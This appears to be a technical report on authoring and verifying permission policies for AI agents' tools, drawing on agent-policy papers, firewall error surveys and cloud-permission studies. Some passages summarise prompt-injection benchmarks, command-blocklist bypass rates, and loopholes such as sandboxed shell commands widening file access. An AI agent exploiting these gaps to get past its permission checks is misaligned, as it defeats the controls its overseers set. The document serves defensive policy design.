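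To see how often such mistakes occur, the team tested AutoCedar on 200 written requirements that had reference policies. AutoCedar produced a policy that allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies passed all their checks but differed from the reference because the floors or ceilings were wrong. In 17 of them, a floor required access that the reference denied, and the solver correctly proved that the policy granted it.

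People might catch more of these errors than a model does, but Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the system with human reviewers. Real documents are probably harder to work with than the test requirements, which a model wrote from precise specifications.

AutoCedar is also meant to help with later changes. It records which sentence led to which condition, so when a reviewer corrects one requirement, only the conditions that depend on it need new approval. The new policy then goes through every check again. At the shop, raising the export limit to 200 tickets would require new approval for only one condition, and the refund rules would stay approved.

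### Checking against safety conditions and past behaviour

In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts rules from tool specifications, which describe what each tool can do; records of harmless tasks, which reveal rules that are too strict; and records of successful attacks, which reveal missing rules.

Their solver doesn't reason about individual calls, with their endless possible arguments. The system reduces each call to a record with a fixed set of fields, such as whether the tool sends data outside, whether the user's task permits it, and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Each field has only a few possible values, so the solver can consider every combination. For a safety condition S, it searches for a record r and a decision v such that

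D(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬S(r, v)

meaning that r is a possible record, the policy gives it decision v, and that decision breaks the safety condition. The policy is ready when no such record exists for any of the conditions. An administrator then reviews the rules before the company uses them.

This result establishes only that no combination of fields breaks a condition on the list, although Zhang and colleagues write that it guarantees the absence of exploitable loopholes. If no field held the number of tickets, exports of 100 and 50,000 tickets would produce the same record, and the rules would have to treat them alike. A model also fills in some fields while the agent runs, and if it misclassifies an attacker's text as the user's, a correct rule gives the wrong decision.

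They tested the finished policies on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents have to follow some instructions from outside sources and ignore others. Across four models, at most 0.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.6 to 11.1 per cent without protection. The drop in completed tasks varied. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, the completion rate fell from 77 to 60 per cent, though it was only 22 per cent with Progent's per-task policies and the same model.

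The policies worked much less well on unfamiliar tasks. When the team used a policy developed on AgentDojo for the AgentDyn tasks, no attack succeeded, but DeepSeek completed only 10 per cent of the tasks. Moving to another benchmark is a bigger change than adding one tool, but the result suggests that a policy built this way will tend to block new tools rather than let them through, and that the shop would need to supply examples of harmless use whenever it added one.

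### Checking against a company's own code

Many companies have no requirements document to approve. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the requirements in an application's code, comments and documentation. For example, a policy for a bookstore application needs three facts: publishers can view their own books (from the documentation), a book's owner is its publisher (from the code), and one publisher can access another's book (from a comment).

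Reparo has one model draft a policy from this evidence and another write test requests with the expected decisions. It doesn't show the drafting model the application's existing policy, because the team didn't trust that policy to be correct. In 228 public code repositories, existing policies often failed validation, at rates from 40.6 per cent for the policy language OpenFGA to 55.7 per cent for Cedar, with a third language, Rego, in between.

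A failed validation doesn't necessarily mean the wrong people have access. In one monitoring platform, all four policy files became valid once the team added a missing configuration file. Some of the repositories are very small projects, so the figures may not apply to companies' internal policies. But if a policy doesn't pass the validator for its own language, its decisions probably haven't been checked carefully either.

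After repairs, 99 to 100 per cent of Reparo's policies were valid. The policies gave the expected decision in 98 to nearly 100 per cent of tests for OpenFGA, 82 to 87 per cent for Cedar and 76 to 80 per cent for Rego. The Cedar and Rego tests more often depended on many conditions at once. Drafting and testing a policy took about five minutes per repository and cost between $0.55 and $1.57, so a company could afford to repeat the process after every release.

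Passing the tests is weaker evidence of a correct policy than it seems, because the policy and the tests come from the same material. In a photo-sharing application, the existing policy let one named user view a public album. Both drafting models wrote a rule that let any signed-in user view it, and their policies passed all 16 tests. Mostofa and colleagues consider this a sensible generalisation, and the album's name supports that view. But the tests would have been the same if the developers had meant to admit only that user.

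The team had people check 390 tests, and 92 to 97 per cent were correct, depending on the language. But the tests left much of each policy untested. For Cedar, tests from a single model exercised only 56 to 70 per cent of the rules.

Reparo instructs its drafting model to follow the code when the sources disagree, which creates another problem for a company whose software has drifted from its documentation. If a developer has changed a lookup tool so that it also sends data to another firm, without updating the documentation, the new policy could well permit the transfer. The shop could use Reparo to draft a first list of requirements for servers it wrote itself, but someone should compare that list with what the shop wants.

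### Checking against a developer's feedback

PolicyBank, Choi and colleagues' method for repairing policy gaps, relies on a developer to watch test runs before launch. After each run, a model reads what the agent did and the developer's feedback, then adds or revises a note about the relevant tool. The note covers when a rule applies, what the agent must verify, who is eligible and what to do. The agent looks up these notes during later conversations.

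On the airline tasks built around policy gaps, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 1 to 74 per cent. Clarifications written by people raised it to 90 per cent. When the model received only a pass or fail result for each run, without the developer's explanations, the rate reached only 31 per cent. A supervisor at the shop who marks a refusal as wrong should therefore add what the agent ought to have done.

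The improvement was less dependable than it looks from those averages. The agent succeeded in all four attempts on only 48 per cent of tasks, compared with 87 per cent when it had the human clarifications. The test was also fairly favourable to the method, because each group of related tasks came straight after the task that had exposed the gap.

PolicyBank's notes change how the agent reads a rule, but they don't stop it from making a forbidden call. Choi and colleagues suggest combining the method with software that enforces policies. The shop could have a person approve a corrected note as a requirement, then run the Cedar loop so that the solver checks the rules against that requirement.

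### Valid, correct and complete

A company that reads "verified policy" in a product description should ask what the supplier verified. There are three different guarantees, and a policy can have one without the next:

| Guarantee | How to check it | An error that gets past the check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is valid | a validator compares it with the schema | AWS's example rule denies a 500-dollar refund |
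| The policy meets the stated requirements | a solver compares it with floors and ceilings | the broad rule allows an export tool that no requirement covers |
| The requirements cover every tool | people compare them with the inventory | the inventory omits a shell on the agent's computer |

A solver can prove that a policy meets its requirements because both are formulas over the same set of possible requests, which the schema determines. If the proof succeeds, no combination of user, tool and arguments in the schema breaks a stated requirement, including combinations nobody has tried.

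The proof doesn't cover tools without requirements. If the head of support had never written the sentence about exports, `export_tickets` would have no floor or ceiling, so no call to it could count as a violation, and the original broad rule would pass every check. AutoCedar likewise doesn't check actions that the requirements document neither allows nor restricts. Cedar denies these actions by default, but only if no broad permit rule matches them.

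By week 26, the shop has reviewed 164 tools. Even if it wrote perfect requirements for those tools and a solver proved that the policy met them all, the broad rule could still leave the 52 tools it hasn't reviewed open to the whole support team.

A small addition would catch this. For every tool in the schema that has no requirement, the shop can set a ceiling that allows nothing. If q is the set of possible calls to such a tool, the check becomes

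A(P) ∩ q = ∅

and the broad rule fails it 52 times. The shop can then narrow the rule or decide on the tools one by one. A newly added export tool would fail the same check as soon as it appeared in the schema.

This works only for tools that are in the schema. AWS builds the schema from the MCP tools behind its gateway, so it leaves out the host program's shell and a script that the agent wrote last week. A solver can't return a counterexample about either of them because its formulas don't represent them. The third guarantee therefore still depends on the inventory.

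### Requirements that depend on earlier calls

Some requirements don't fit the floor-and-ceiling check, because they concern a sequence of calls. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of workflows that end in the same action, which breaks company policy in one workflow and is acceptable in the other. For example, sending a marketing campaign to an outside platform is routine unless an earlier step added internal pricing to the draft. A model detected 9 per cent of the violations when given only the final action, and 96 per cent when it also reconstructed what had happened earlier.

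Cedar rules on AWS's gateway have this weakness because they can use the user's details and the current call's arguments, but not the agent's earlier calls. AWS has responded with a second policy language, Dogwood, which accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds conditions about the session so far. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a rule can require an approval before a transfer, stop an action after a set number of calls, or keep a running total within a budget. The shop could use Dogwood to cap a day's exports if they all happened in one session. AWS describes its formal comparison of policies in terms of Cedar, so a team should check whether the comparison covers Dogwood's added conditions before relying on it.

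### What research on enforcement leaves out

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review of 39 papers, Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism assumed a correct policy from a trustworthy author. None of the papers studied what happens when a policy's author grants too much by mistake, contradicts an earlier rule, or chooses a broad permission because a narrow one takes longer to write.

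Rashidi suspects that such mistakes cause at least as much harm as failures of enforcement. One paper in the review tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub, and 69 to 99 per cent of them could be bypassed, depending on the method of attack. The review's search wasn't exhaustive, so it may have missed relevant work, but Choi and colleagues make the same complaint about the enforcement systems they surveyed.

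AutoCedar and Reparo supply some of the missing measurements. About one in ten of AutoCedar's finished policies was wrong because of its requirements, and around half of the policies in Reparo's repositories were invalid. Neither figure measures how often a busy administrator, writing rules for an agent's tools, allows something the company didn't intend.

### Tests to run whenever a tool is added

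Software teams rerun regression tests after every change to check that what worked before still works. A permission policy needs regression tests too, and they should run when the list of tools changes as well as when someone edits the rules.

AWS's analysis program can compare two versions of a policy and report, for each tool, whether the new one is equivalent or more permissive. This is useful because an edit that looks stricter can make a policy more permissive. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders above 200 units. The new version allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition units, which the old one refused.

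Comparing versions of the policy wouldn't reveal the shop's problem with `export_tickets`, however, because the policy stayed the same when the supplier added the tool. The shop can instead compare its policy with a copy that has one extra rule forbidding the new tool. If the two are equivalent, nobody can use the tool yet. If the original is more permissive, some existing rule already allows at least one call to it, and the shop should block the tool until someone has reviewed it.

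Once the reviewers have written a requirement, the shop can rebuild the schema from the current tool list and rerun every floor and ceiling, including those for older tools. A forbid rule that someone wrote too broadly for the new tool would show up here as a failed floor somewhere else. The shop should also keep a few concrete calls and send them through the real gateway, since the proof covers the rules but not the way the software applies them:

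| Test call | Expected decision | What a wrong decision would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A support worker exports 100 tickets | allow | the exception is missing or too narrow |
| A support worker exports 101 tickets | deny | the forbid rule isn't active |
| A warehouse worker exports 10 tickets | deny | a permit rule covers more than the support team |
| A support worker looks up one ticket | allow | the new rule also blocks other tools |

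Calls on either side of a limit are worth saving as tests because people often confuse "less than" with "at most", as AWS's refund example shows. Every counterexample from the drafting loop and every mistake that staff report should become a test too. A saved test of a voluntary cancellation, for instance, would have caught the airline's overcorrected insurance rule before it took effect.

Calls from harmless past tasks also make good tests, since a new rule that denies one of them is probably too strict. (Cloud providers also generate rules from logs of past calls.) The shop should check these calls against the policy without executing them, so that no customer gets a second refund. AWS also has a log-only setting that records what a rule would have done without enforcing it. The shop can use this setting to try out a stricter rule, but not to hold back an unreviewed tool, because a forbid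 rule in this setting doesn't block anything.

The tests need checking too, and a simple way is to delete one rule from a copy of the policy and run everything again. Vatsa and colleagues did this with a rule against downloading tracks under embargo, and the solver immediately found a producer who could download one. If the shop deletes its export limit and no test fails, the tests don't cover that rule, and a later edit could remove it without anyone noticing.

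## Keeping the rule set small: evidence from firewalls

Every tool the shop reviews adds at least one rule to its policy, and many repairs add another. Most agent policies are too new to show the effects of years of such additions. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for AI agents and found that 66.5 per cent were less than six months old. Only 31 of the files declared any permissions. Firewall administrators have kept rule lists for much longer, and researchers have counted the mistakes in them.

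### How one rule hides another

A firewall decides which packets (small units of network traffic) may pass between networks. Its rules describe packets by source address, destination address, protocol and port (a number that usually identifies a service such as email). Many firewalls compare each packet with the rules from top to bottom and apply the first rule that matches. If no rule matches, the firewall applies a default, which is normally to deny the packet.

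Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*, express this as a formula. Let rᵢ(x) be true when rule i matches packet x, and Pᵢ(x) be true when the list from rule i onwards lets x through. Then

Pᵢ(x) = rᵢ(x) ∨ Pᵢ₊₁(x) if rule i permits

Pᵢ(x) = ¬rᵢ(x) ∧ Pᵢ₊₁(x) if rule i denies

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". After the last rule the value is false, which is the default of deny. If an early permit rule matches a packet, the first line is true whatever the later rules contain.

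Bhatt, Okita and Rao (2008), in *Fast, Cheap, and In Control*, give an example with four rules. With names in place of their addresses, it looks like this:

| Rule | Decision | Service | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permit | remote login | office network | office network |
| 2 | deny | remote login | office network | payroll servers |
| 3 | permit | remote login and web | office network | one payroll server |
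| 4 | deny | any | anywhere | anywhere |

The payroll servers are part of the office network, so rule 1 matches every packet that rule 2 could match. Rule 2 never takes effect, and anyone in the office can try to log in to the payroll servers. In general, if Mᵢ is the set of packets that rule i matches, earlier rules hide rule i completely when

Mᵢ ⊆ M₁ ∪ … ∪ Mᵢ₋₁

Rule 3 is only partly hidden. Its permission for remote login has no effect, but its permission for web traffic does.

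Suppose an administrator added rule 1 for one weekend so that contractors could move some servers. Putting a rule at the top is the quickest way to make an exception, because the administrator doesn't have to understand the other rules. The rule stays after the weekend because everything works and nobody complains.

If the administrator deleted rule 1 a year later, rule 2 would take effect and block remote login to all the payroll servers, including the one rule 3 was supposed to exempt, because rule 2 comes before rule 3. Staff who had used that login all year would lose it, and the administrator would probably put rule 1 back.

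Temporary changes like this happen in practice. Jayaraman and colleagues found that when a rule set at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, differed from its intended state, the cause was commonly a change an administrator had made while debugging a live problem.

### Two surveys of configuration errors

The best-known figures come from *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), by Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University. Wool checked 37 rule sets, collected from Check Point firewalls in 2000 and 2001, for 12 errors. These included letting any service in from outside and allowing access to the firewall itself over an insecure connection. Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and only one firewall had just a single error.

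Wool measured the complexity of a rule set as

RC = rules + objects + interfaces × (interfaces − 1) / 2

Objects are the named computers, networks and groups that the rules refer to. Interfaces are the firewall's network connections, and the last term counts the pairs of interfaces that traffic can pass between. A firewall with the survey's average of 144 rules and 968 objects, and with four interfaces, would score

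144 + 968 + 6 = 1,118

The number of errors rose with complexity (RC), roughly as ln(RC) + 1.5, which gives 8.5 errors out of 12 for this firewall. Every firewall with three or fewer errors had a complexity score below 100, but two others below 100 had at least six errors.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, of which 54 came from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's. This time there were 36 possible errors, none specific to one manufacturer. The two products organise their rules differently, so Wool needed a new measure that would give comparable scores:

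FC = rules × interfaces + objects (Check Point)

FC = lines in the configuration file − 50 (Cisco)

The 50 allows for standard lines that have little to do with filtering. The number of errors again rose with complexity and was about 8 × log₁₀(FC) − 10, which gives 14 errors for a score of 1,000 and 22 for a score of 10,000. More than 60 per cent of the firewalls had a rule that let some computers use any service at any destination.

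The formula fits Cisco firewalls less well than Check Point ones. The median Cisco firewall scored 315, for which the formula predicts 10 errors, but the median number of errors was six. In the longer report on this survey, *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, Wool suggests that Cisco's product was harder to use, which encouraged administrators to write less. If so, an agent product that adds a permanent rule with one click could encourage people to add more rules. But the survey included only five Cisco firewalls with scores of 1,000 or more, and those were about as badly configured as the worst Check Point firewalls.

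Check Point's version 4.1 had safer default settings and a set-up wizard, which together could have prevented five of the original 12 errors. In the first survey, the average fell from 9.63 errors in earlier versions to 7.17 in version 4.1 and later, about half of the possible improvement. Wool suggests this is probably because companies that upgraded kept their old rules, with all the old permissions. The errors in the second survey all came from rules that administrators had written themselves, and the software version made no significant difference. An agent product that introduces a safer default may likewise do little for a company that keeps its broad allow rules.

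### How much the surveys prove

Neither sample was random. The first came from organisations paying for an outside audit of their firewall, and the second from organisations willing to buy auditing software, so both may contain unusually complex and badly configured firewalls. Wool co-founded AlgoSec, which sells the software, and had a commercial interest in showing that administrators need help. The papers disclose this connection. The errors are specific enough for another auditor to check, but the rule sets are confidential.

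Wool judged the firewalls against general good practice, without knowing what each company wanted its firewall to do. So a firewall could pass all 36 checks and still permit something its owner meant to forbid, and this kind of gap matters most for an agent's policy.

The link between size and errors also has more than one possible explanation. Wool concludes that complex rule sets are too hard for administrators to manage. But a longer list has more chances to contain each error, even if administrators take the same care over every rule. Larger rule sets may also belong to larger companies with older systems and more administrators. The surveys support the prediction that a long rule set will contain more kinds of error, but they don't show that shortening it would make administrators more careful.

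Length may not be the best measure of a policy's complexity. Chen, Chowdhury and colleagues propose in *Towards Quantification of Firewall Policy Complexity* that a lack of modular structure and conflicts between rules also make a policy complex. They present these as hypotheses to test in user studies.

### What happens to a rule set over the years

Wool's surveys compare different firewalls, each at one point in time, so they can't show whether a rule set gets worse as it ages. Two other studies followed configurations over time, but neither counted errors.

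Kim, Benson and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Network Configuration*, used five years of saved configuration files from Georgia Tech and the University of Wisconsin. At Georgia Tech, the number of access-control lines across all firewalls grew sixfold. Operators added lines more than twice as often as they deleted them on both campuses:

| Changes to firewall files over five years | Georgia Tech | Wisconsin |
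|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 249,595 | 193,499 |
| Lines deleted | 118,571 | 73,827 |
| Lines added for each line deleted | 2.1 | 2.6 |

New firewalls account for part of the growth, and some of the new lines were surely necessary. Operators tended to delete lines only when something prompted them to. In early 2008, for example, Georgia Tech removed several parts of its network, which made hundreds of access-control lines on its routers obsolete, and the operators deleted them in one clean-up.

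Bhatt and colleagues observed a firewall migration for nearly two years. Administrators cleaned up the rules by hand as they moved them to the new firewall, which at first had fewer partly hidden rules than the old one. Both rule sets then grew steadily, and so did the number of partly hidden rules. The team describes the effect of the clean-up as "only temporary". This is a single case, but it suggests that an agent's policy needs regular pruning rather than one big clean-up.

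Azure had more lasting success with a list of more than 3,000 rules that had grown ad hoc over several years. Updates to it often caused errors and outages. Jayaraman and colleagues separated the connections they understood from those nobody could account for. For the first group they wrote tests, called contracts, stating what the firewall had to permit or deny. They ran the contracts before each change and added new ones afterward to cover it. This let them cut the list to under 1,000 lines without a major outage.

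The shop could shrink an old policy in the same way, using its floors and ceilings as the contracts and removing a few rules at a time. Batfish's *Safely refactoring ACLs and firewall rules* shows how to compare the old and new versions of a firewall list before the new one goes live. A similar comparison would catch effects that the tests miss.

### Finding rules that do nothing

Logs are an obvious place to look for rules to delete. In one case, Bhatt and colleagues checked about 350 rules against six months of firewall logs and found that many had never matched anything. The customer removed every rule with fewer than 1,000 matches, except those for two address ranges. That made the list much shorter, but some rules still hid others.

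A rule's count may be zero because nobody needs the rule any more, or because an earlier rule catches all its traffic first. In the payroll example, the log would show no matches for rule 2. Deleting it wouldn't change what the firewall permits, but it would remove the only sign that somebody once wanted to keep the office out of the payroll servers. Before deleting an unused rule, an administrator should check whether another rule hides it and, if so, which of the two is wrong.

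A rule is redundant if removing it changes no decision. Hidden rules are one kind of redundant rule, but a rule can also be redundant because of what follows it. If the payroll list had a ban on web traffic just before rule 4, removing the ban would change nothing, because rule 4 denies the same packets. Some redundant rules, such as the shop's explicit ban on `delete_event`, are worth keeping as a safeguard against later changes.

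Software can check whether a rule is redundant by comparing the policy with a copy that lacks that rule. *Hardness of Firewall Analysis* (Elmallah and Gouda) proves that checking redundancy and several related properties is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every rule set, but Azure's checks usually take a fraction of a second. Static checks don't show how a faulty rule affects real traffic, so Al Farooq, Akash and Sarker (2026) use firewall logs to trace which rule led to each decision.

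In firewall research, a rule set is complete if every packet matches at least one rule. A final "deny everything" rule is enough to meet this definition, just as a default makes any agent policy cover every request. One design method requires more thought from the administrator, who draws a decision diagram that branches on one property at a time, such as source, destination or service, and must end every branch in a decision. Software then turns the diagram into an ordered list of rules and removes the redundant ones.

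For the shop, the diagram could branch on agent, tool and type of argument. Staff would have to decide what happens when a refund concerns another customer's order, because the diagram would have an unfinished branch until they did. Bhatt and colleagues object to designs in which each packet matches exactly one rule, because lists can be much shorter when rules are allowed to overlap. Their objection is fair for the finished list, but weaker against using a diagram to find forgotten cases.

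### Splitting a policy by agent

Wool recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. Splitting a rule set this way may leave more errors to fix. By the formula, a firewall with a complexity of 10,000 would have about 22 kinds of error, while ten firewalls of 1,000 would have about 14 each, or 140 in total. The benefit is that each network sits behind a firewall with fewer kinds of error, and a mistake in one firewall exposes only the network behind it.

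The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose the shop runs three agents under one policy with 90 rules. Every rule applies to all three agents, so the staff must consider 270 combinations of rule and agent. Wool's second measure multiplies rules by interfaces for a similar reason. If each rule serves only one agent, three separate policies would reduce this to 90, and a mistaken permission for the support agent wouldn't extend to the agent that writes weekly reports.

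Splitting by connector also makes each file shorter and lets the person who knows the payment service maintain its rules. But if an agent reads customer records through one connector and sends email through another, neither file would show the danger of combining them. A sensible arrangement is one policy per agent, with a section for each connector and another for rules about combinations. Bans that apply to every agent can stay in the security team's shared list.

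Someone should still check separately managed rules together. At Wisconsin, department administrators often managed their own firewall rules, but a member of the central IT staff checked the files for consistency before uploading them.

### Giving every exception an end date

If the shop makes two exceptions a week and each lasts four weeks, about eight are in force at any time. Without expiry dates, 104 would be in force after a year. None of these firewall studies tested expiry dates, so the case for using them rests on this arithmetic and on Bhatt and colleagues' observation that the effect of manual clean-up wore off quickly.

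Current products don't always help keep the rule set small. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a Claude Code user chooses not to be asked again, approval for file edits lasts until the session ends, but approval for a shell command is permanent for that command in that project folder. A developer who approves a command this way for one afternoon's work could therefore leave a permanent rule behind.

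Like an approval in the registry, an exception needs an owner, a reason and an end date that software enforces. If the product can't expire rules itself, a scheduled job can delete them. The owner should get a warning before the rule expires and should have to give a reason for any extension. A team is a safer owner than a single employee, who may leave.

Staff should also test the policy without the temporary rule on the day they create that rule. In the payroll example, this test would have revealed that rule 2 blocked the server that rule 3 was meant to exempt. The administrator could have swapped the two rules that day, and the people who needed the server would not have noticed the temporary rule's deletion on Monday.

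### Testing the order of rules

Agent products resolve overlapping rules in different ways. Claude Code and Docker's software each check their lists in a fixed sequence, as described earlier. OpenCode, another coding agent, reads one ordered list and applies the last rule that matches, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*. If a developer writes rules that deny `git push`, ask about every shell command, and allow all `git` commands, in that order, OpenCode would allow `git push` because the last rule also matches it.

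| Command | Claude Code | Docker | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git push origin main` | deny | deny | allow |
| `git status` | ask | allow | allow |
| `make` | ask | ask | ask |

The ban on pushing code has no effect in OpenCode, because the permission for all `git` commands comes later. Moving the ban to the end would fix this. In Claude Code, the allow rule has no effect, because the ask rule covers every shell command. Anthropic explains that making a rule more specific doesn't change the order in which Claude Code checks it, so an administrator who wants an exception to a broad ban has to narrow the ban itself.

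The order in which a product loads its files matters too. OpenCode loads global rules before an agent's own rules, so an agent's rule can override a company-wide ban. A single product may also resolve conflicts in two ways. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* (2026), users can't override an administrator's ban on reading a file with the built-in tool, but for shell commands in the sandbox, permission to read a file overrides a ban, so users can widen access. A test of a protected file should therefore try to open it with both the built-in tool and a sandboxed shell command.

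Copying a policy to another product requires particular care. Bhatt and colleagues describe support staff who re-entered a firewall's rules by hand on a newer model. The two firewalls had almost the same number of rules (353 and 354), but the old one had six deny rules and the new one had 12. Some rules were missing, some were out of order and some had the wrong decision. Saved test calls with their expected decisions would catch such mistakes more reliably than a rule count.

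### Where the comparison with firewalls fails

A firewall rule refers to things with fixed definitions, such as port numbers. There are 65,536 of them and no supplier can add another, so a rule that covers all ports matches the same set today as it did in 2001. But a wildcard for the ticketing connector covers more operations each time the supplier adds a tool. An existing tool can also change what it does without changing its name, as `get_tracking` did when it began to share customers' addresses.

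The difference is smaller for addresses, because companies reassign them. Jayaraman and colleagues report that Azure's general policies seldom change, while the addresses that implement them change constantly. A rule can then apply to a different machine from the one its author intended. But a company can look up its own addresses, whereas the shop has no such record of what the carrier's server does. Removing old rules won't reveal a changed tool, so a small policy still needs the drift checks described earlier.

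An agent policy can also be short because it was written carelessly. If the shop replaced 16 rules for its ticketing tools with a single wildcard that allows the whole connector, its policy would be 15 rules shorter but more permissive.

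## Removing permissions that go unused: evidence from cloud accounts

Administrators of cloud accounts have written short, permissive policies like that for years, and researchers have measured how much those policies allow. A cloud provider's identity and access management system (IAM) checks each request to the provider's services. In each request, an identity tries to perform an action on a resource. The identity may be a person, a program, or a role that people and programs take on for a particular job. In AWS, for example, the action `s3:GetObject` reads a file from the storage service S3, and the resource is the file's location. Policies grant actions to identities, and AWS refuses any request that no policy allows.

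Almost everyone has too many permissions, even in a system that denies by default. The default applies only to actions that nobody has granted, and people grant far more than they need. As with an agent's tools, people soon notice a missing permission but not an unnecessary one. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often don't know exactly which permissions their application needs, and that broad policies help them work faster early on. Tightening the policy later takes time and expertise.

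### How a wildcard grows

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Identity and Access Management* (2022) that an average cloud service has 50 actions and some have more than 500. Instead of listing the actions an application needs, a developer can write `s3:*` for every action in S3, or `s3:Get*` for every S3 action whose name starts with "Get". Like a wildcard for an agent's connector, these wildcards also grant any matching action that AWS adds later.

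Suppose a service has 50 actions, an application uses two of them, and the provider adds five more each year (an invented rate). A wildcard grants 48 unnecessary actions at the start and 68 after four years, while a policy that lists only the two necessary actions grants no unnecessary ones throughout.

Ready-made policies can gain permissions in a similar way, because the provider maintains them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, describe how AWS mistakenly added `s3:GetObject` to a policy for its support service in December 2021. AWS had meant the service to see information about files but not their contents.

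### What 789 applications needed

Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured excess permissions in serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. Their program, PrivLess, first reads the configuration file where the developers declared each function's permissions. It then follows each function's code, including any other code the function uses, and lists the calls to AWS services.

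Next, PrivLess looks up the permission that each call requires. No cloud provider publishes a complete list, so the researchers combined six kinds of evidence, such as AWS's documentation and naming conventions, and gave the more reliable kinds more weight. PrivLess drops any inferred permission that the developer didn't grant, on the assumption that the application already works. It keeps some permissions that the code doesn't visibly use, provided that the function uses the same service in a similar way and no other function in the application visibly uses them. Any granted permission outside the resulting set counts as excess.

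The sample came from public GitHub projects with at least ten stars. In 789 applications, developers had granted 538,390 permissions, counting every action that a wildcard covered. PrivLess found that the applications required 1,896, which is 99.65 per cent fewer. On average, each application was granted about 682 permissions and required 2.4 (the paper prints 683, but its totals give 682). The medians were 9 granted and 1 required.

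The averages and medians differ so much because of wildcards:

| Actions in the policy | Applications | Average permissions granted | Share of all grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one wildcard | 184 | 2,878 | 98% |
| No wildcard | 605 | 15 | 2% |

The average of 682 isn't typical of either group. Replacing the wildcards with short lists would eliminate nearly all of the 538,390 grants, but the median shows that ordinary applications also tend to have more permissions than they need. The two medians come from separate rankings, so they don't mean that a typical application has exactly eight unneeded permissions. PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7 per cent, and none in the rest.

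Some of the unneeded permissions were dangerous. Ninety-three applications had permissions that an attacker could use to gain further access, but only 19 needed them. Another 12 had permissions that could be used to interfere with logging or alarms, and none needed them.

The individual cases resemble mistakes a company could make with agents. In one application, five functions that create, list, read, update and delete records share a policy with six database actions, so the function that lists records can also delete them. A restaurant application uses a wildcard to give all its functions permission to release new software, although only the company's release process needs it. That wildcard accounts for 517 of the application's 570 grants. A photo application permits seven face-recognition actions that its code never uses.

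Giving each function its own policy helps, but doesn't remove all the excess. The 52 applications that did this had an average of 23 permissions, compared with 739 for the 699 applications with a single shared policy. PrivLess could still have cut the separate policies by 41 per cent. A company that splits its policy by agent, as the evidence from firewalls suggests it should, would therefore still need to prune.

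The comparison of 538,390 with 1,896 probably exaggerates the excess, because the paper appears to count the two sides differently. The photo application grants 29 actions to each of 18 functions, which the paper counts as 522 permissions. The paper counts the 22 required actions only once, although the proposed policy grants all 22 to every function, which makes 396. Counted consistently, the reduction is 24 per cent instead of the reported 95.8 per cent. The inconsistency affects the total less, because the applications averaged only 1.6 functions. A function that needs one S3 action but receives all of them has far too many permissions under either method.

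PrivLess can also miss necessary permissions. It doesn't detect calls that go through some third-party libraries or direct web requests, so it may treat the permissions for those calls as excess. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested for this by running applications with their original and reduced policies. On AWS itself, 15 functions worked with both policies and six failed with both. Across AWS and a local simulation, two functions worked with the original policy but failed with the reduced one. The researchers attribute one failure to a call that PrivLess missed in third-party code and the other to random behaviour in the application.

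The applications may not be typical of what companies run, since public projects include teaching examples and templates. The method also requires that a program's code determine which calls it can make. An agent chooses its tools as it works, so a company has to estimate the agent's needs from its past calls.

### What the industry figures count

Security companies have published similar figures from logs for several years. In 2022, Unit 42 analysed more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts and found that 99 per cent had excessive permissions. It counted an identity as having excessive permissions if even one had gone unused for 60 days, so a role that used 49 of its 50 permissions would count the same as one that used none. Unit 42's usage rates are more informative. Identities used between 0.68 and 3.8 per cent of their permissions, depending on the type of policy. Ready-made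 policies from cloud providers granted 2.5 times as many permissions as those that customers wrote.

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) draws on more than 500 risk assessments and reports that identities used 1 per cent of their granted permissions. Microsoft counted permissions, whereas Unit 42's 99 per cent is a share of identities, so the two figures are not complements even though they add up to 100. If 100 roles each used 49 of 50 permissions, Unit 42 would call all of them excessive, while Microsoft would report 98 per cent of permissions in use.

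Administrators and abandoned accounts probably explain much of Microsoft's 1 per cent figure. More than half of the identities had access to everything, and more than 60 per cent had used no permissions in 90 days. The main cloud platforms have over 40,000 permissions, so an administrator with all of them would have to use more than 400 to reach 1 per cent.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), produced with the security company Cyera, is a newer study that covers workplace applications instead of cloud infrastructure. It examined 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers and found that 96 per cent of the permissions went unused over 90 days. But in most applications only four workers in 100 did anything, so the figure largely reflects people who never used the application. Among those who did, 83 per cent of permissions went unused.

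| Study | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2022 | cloud identities with at least one unused permission | 60 days | 99% |
| Microsoft, 2023 | cloud permissions that identities used | not stated | 1% |
| Oso, 2026 | workers' application permissions that went unused | 90 days | 96% |
| Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026 | applications with more permissions than their code needs | none, based on code | 47.7% |

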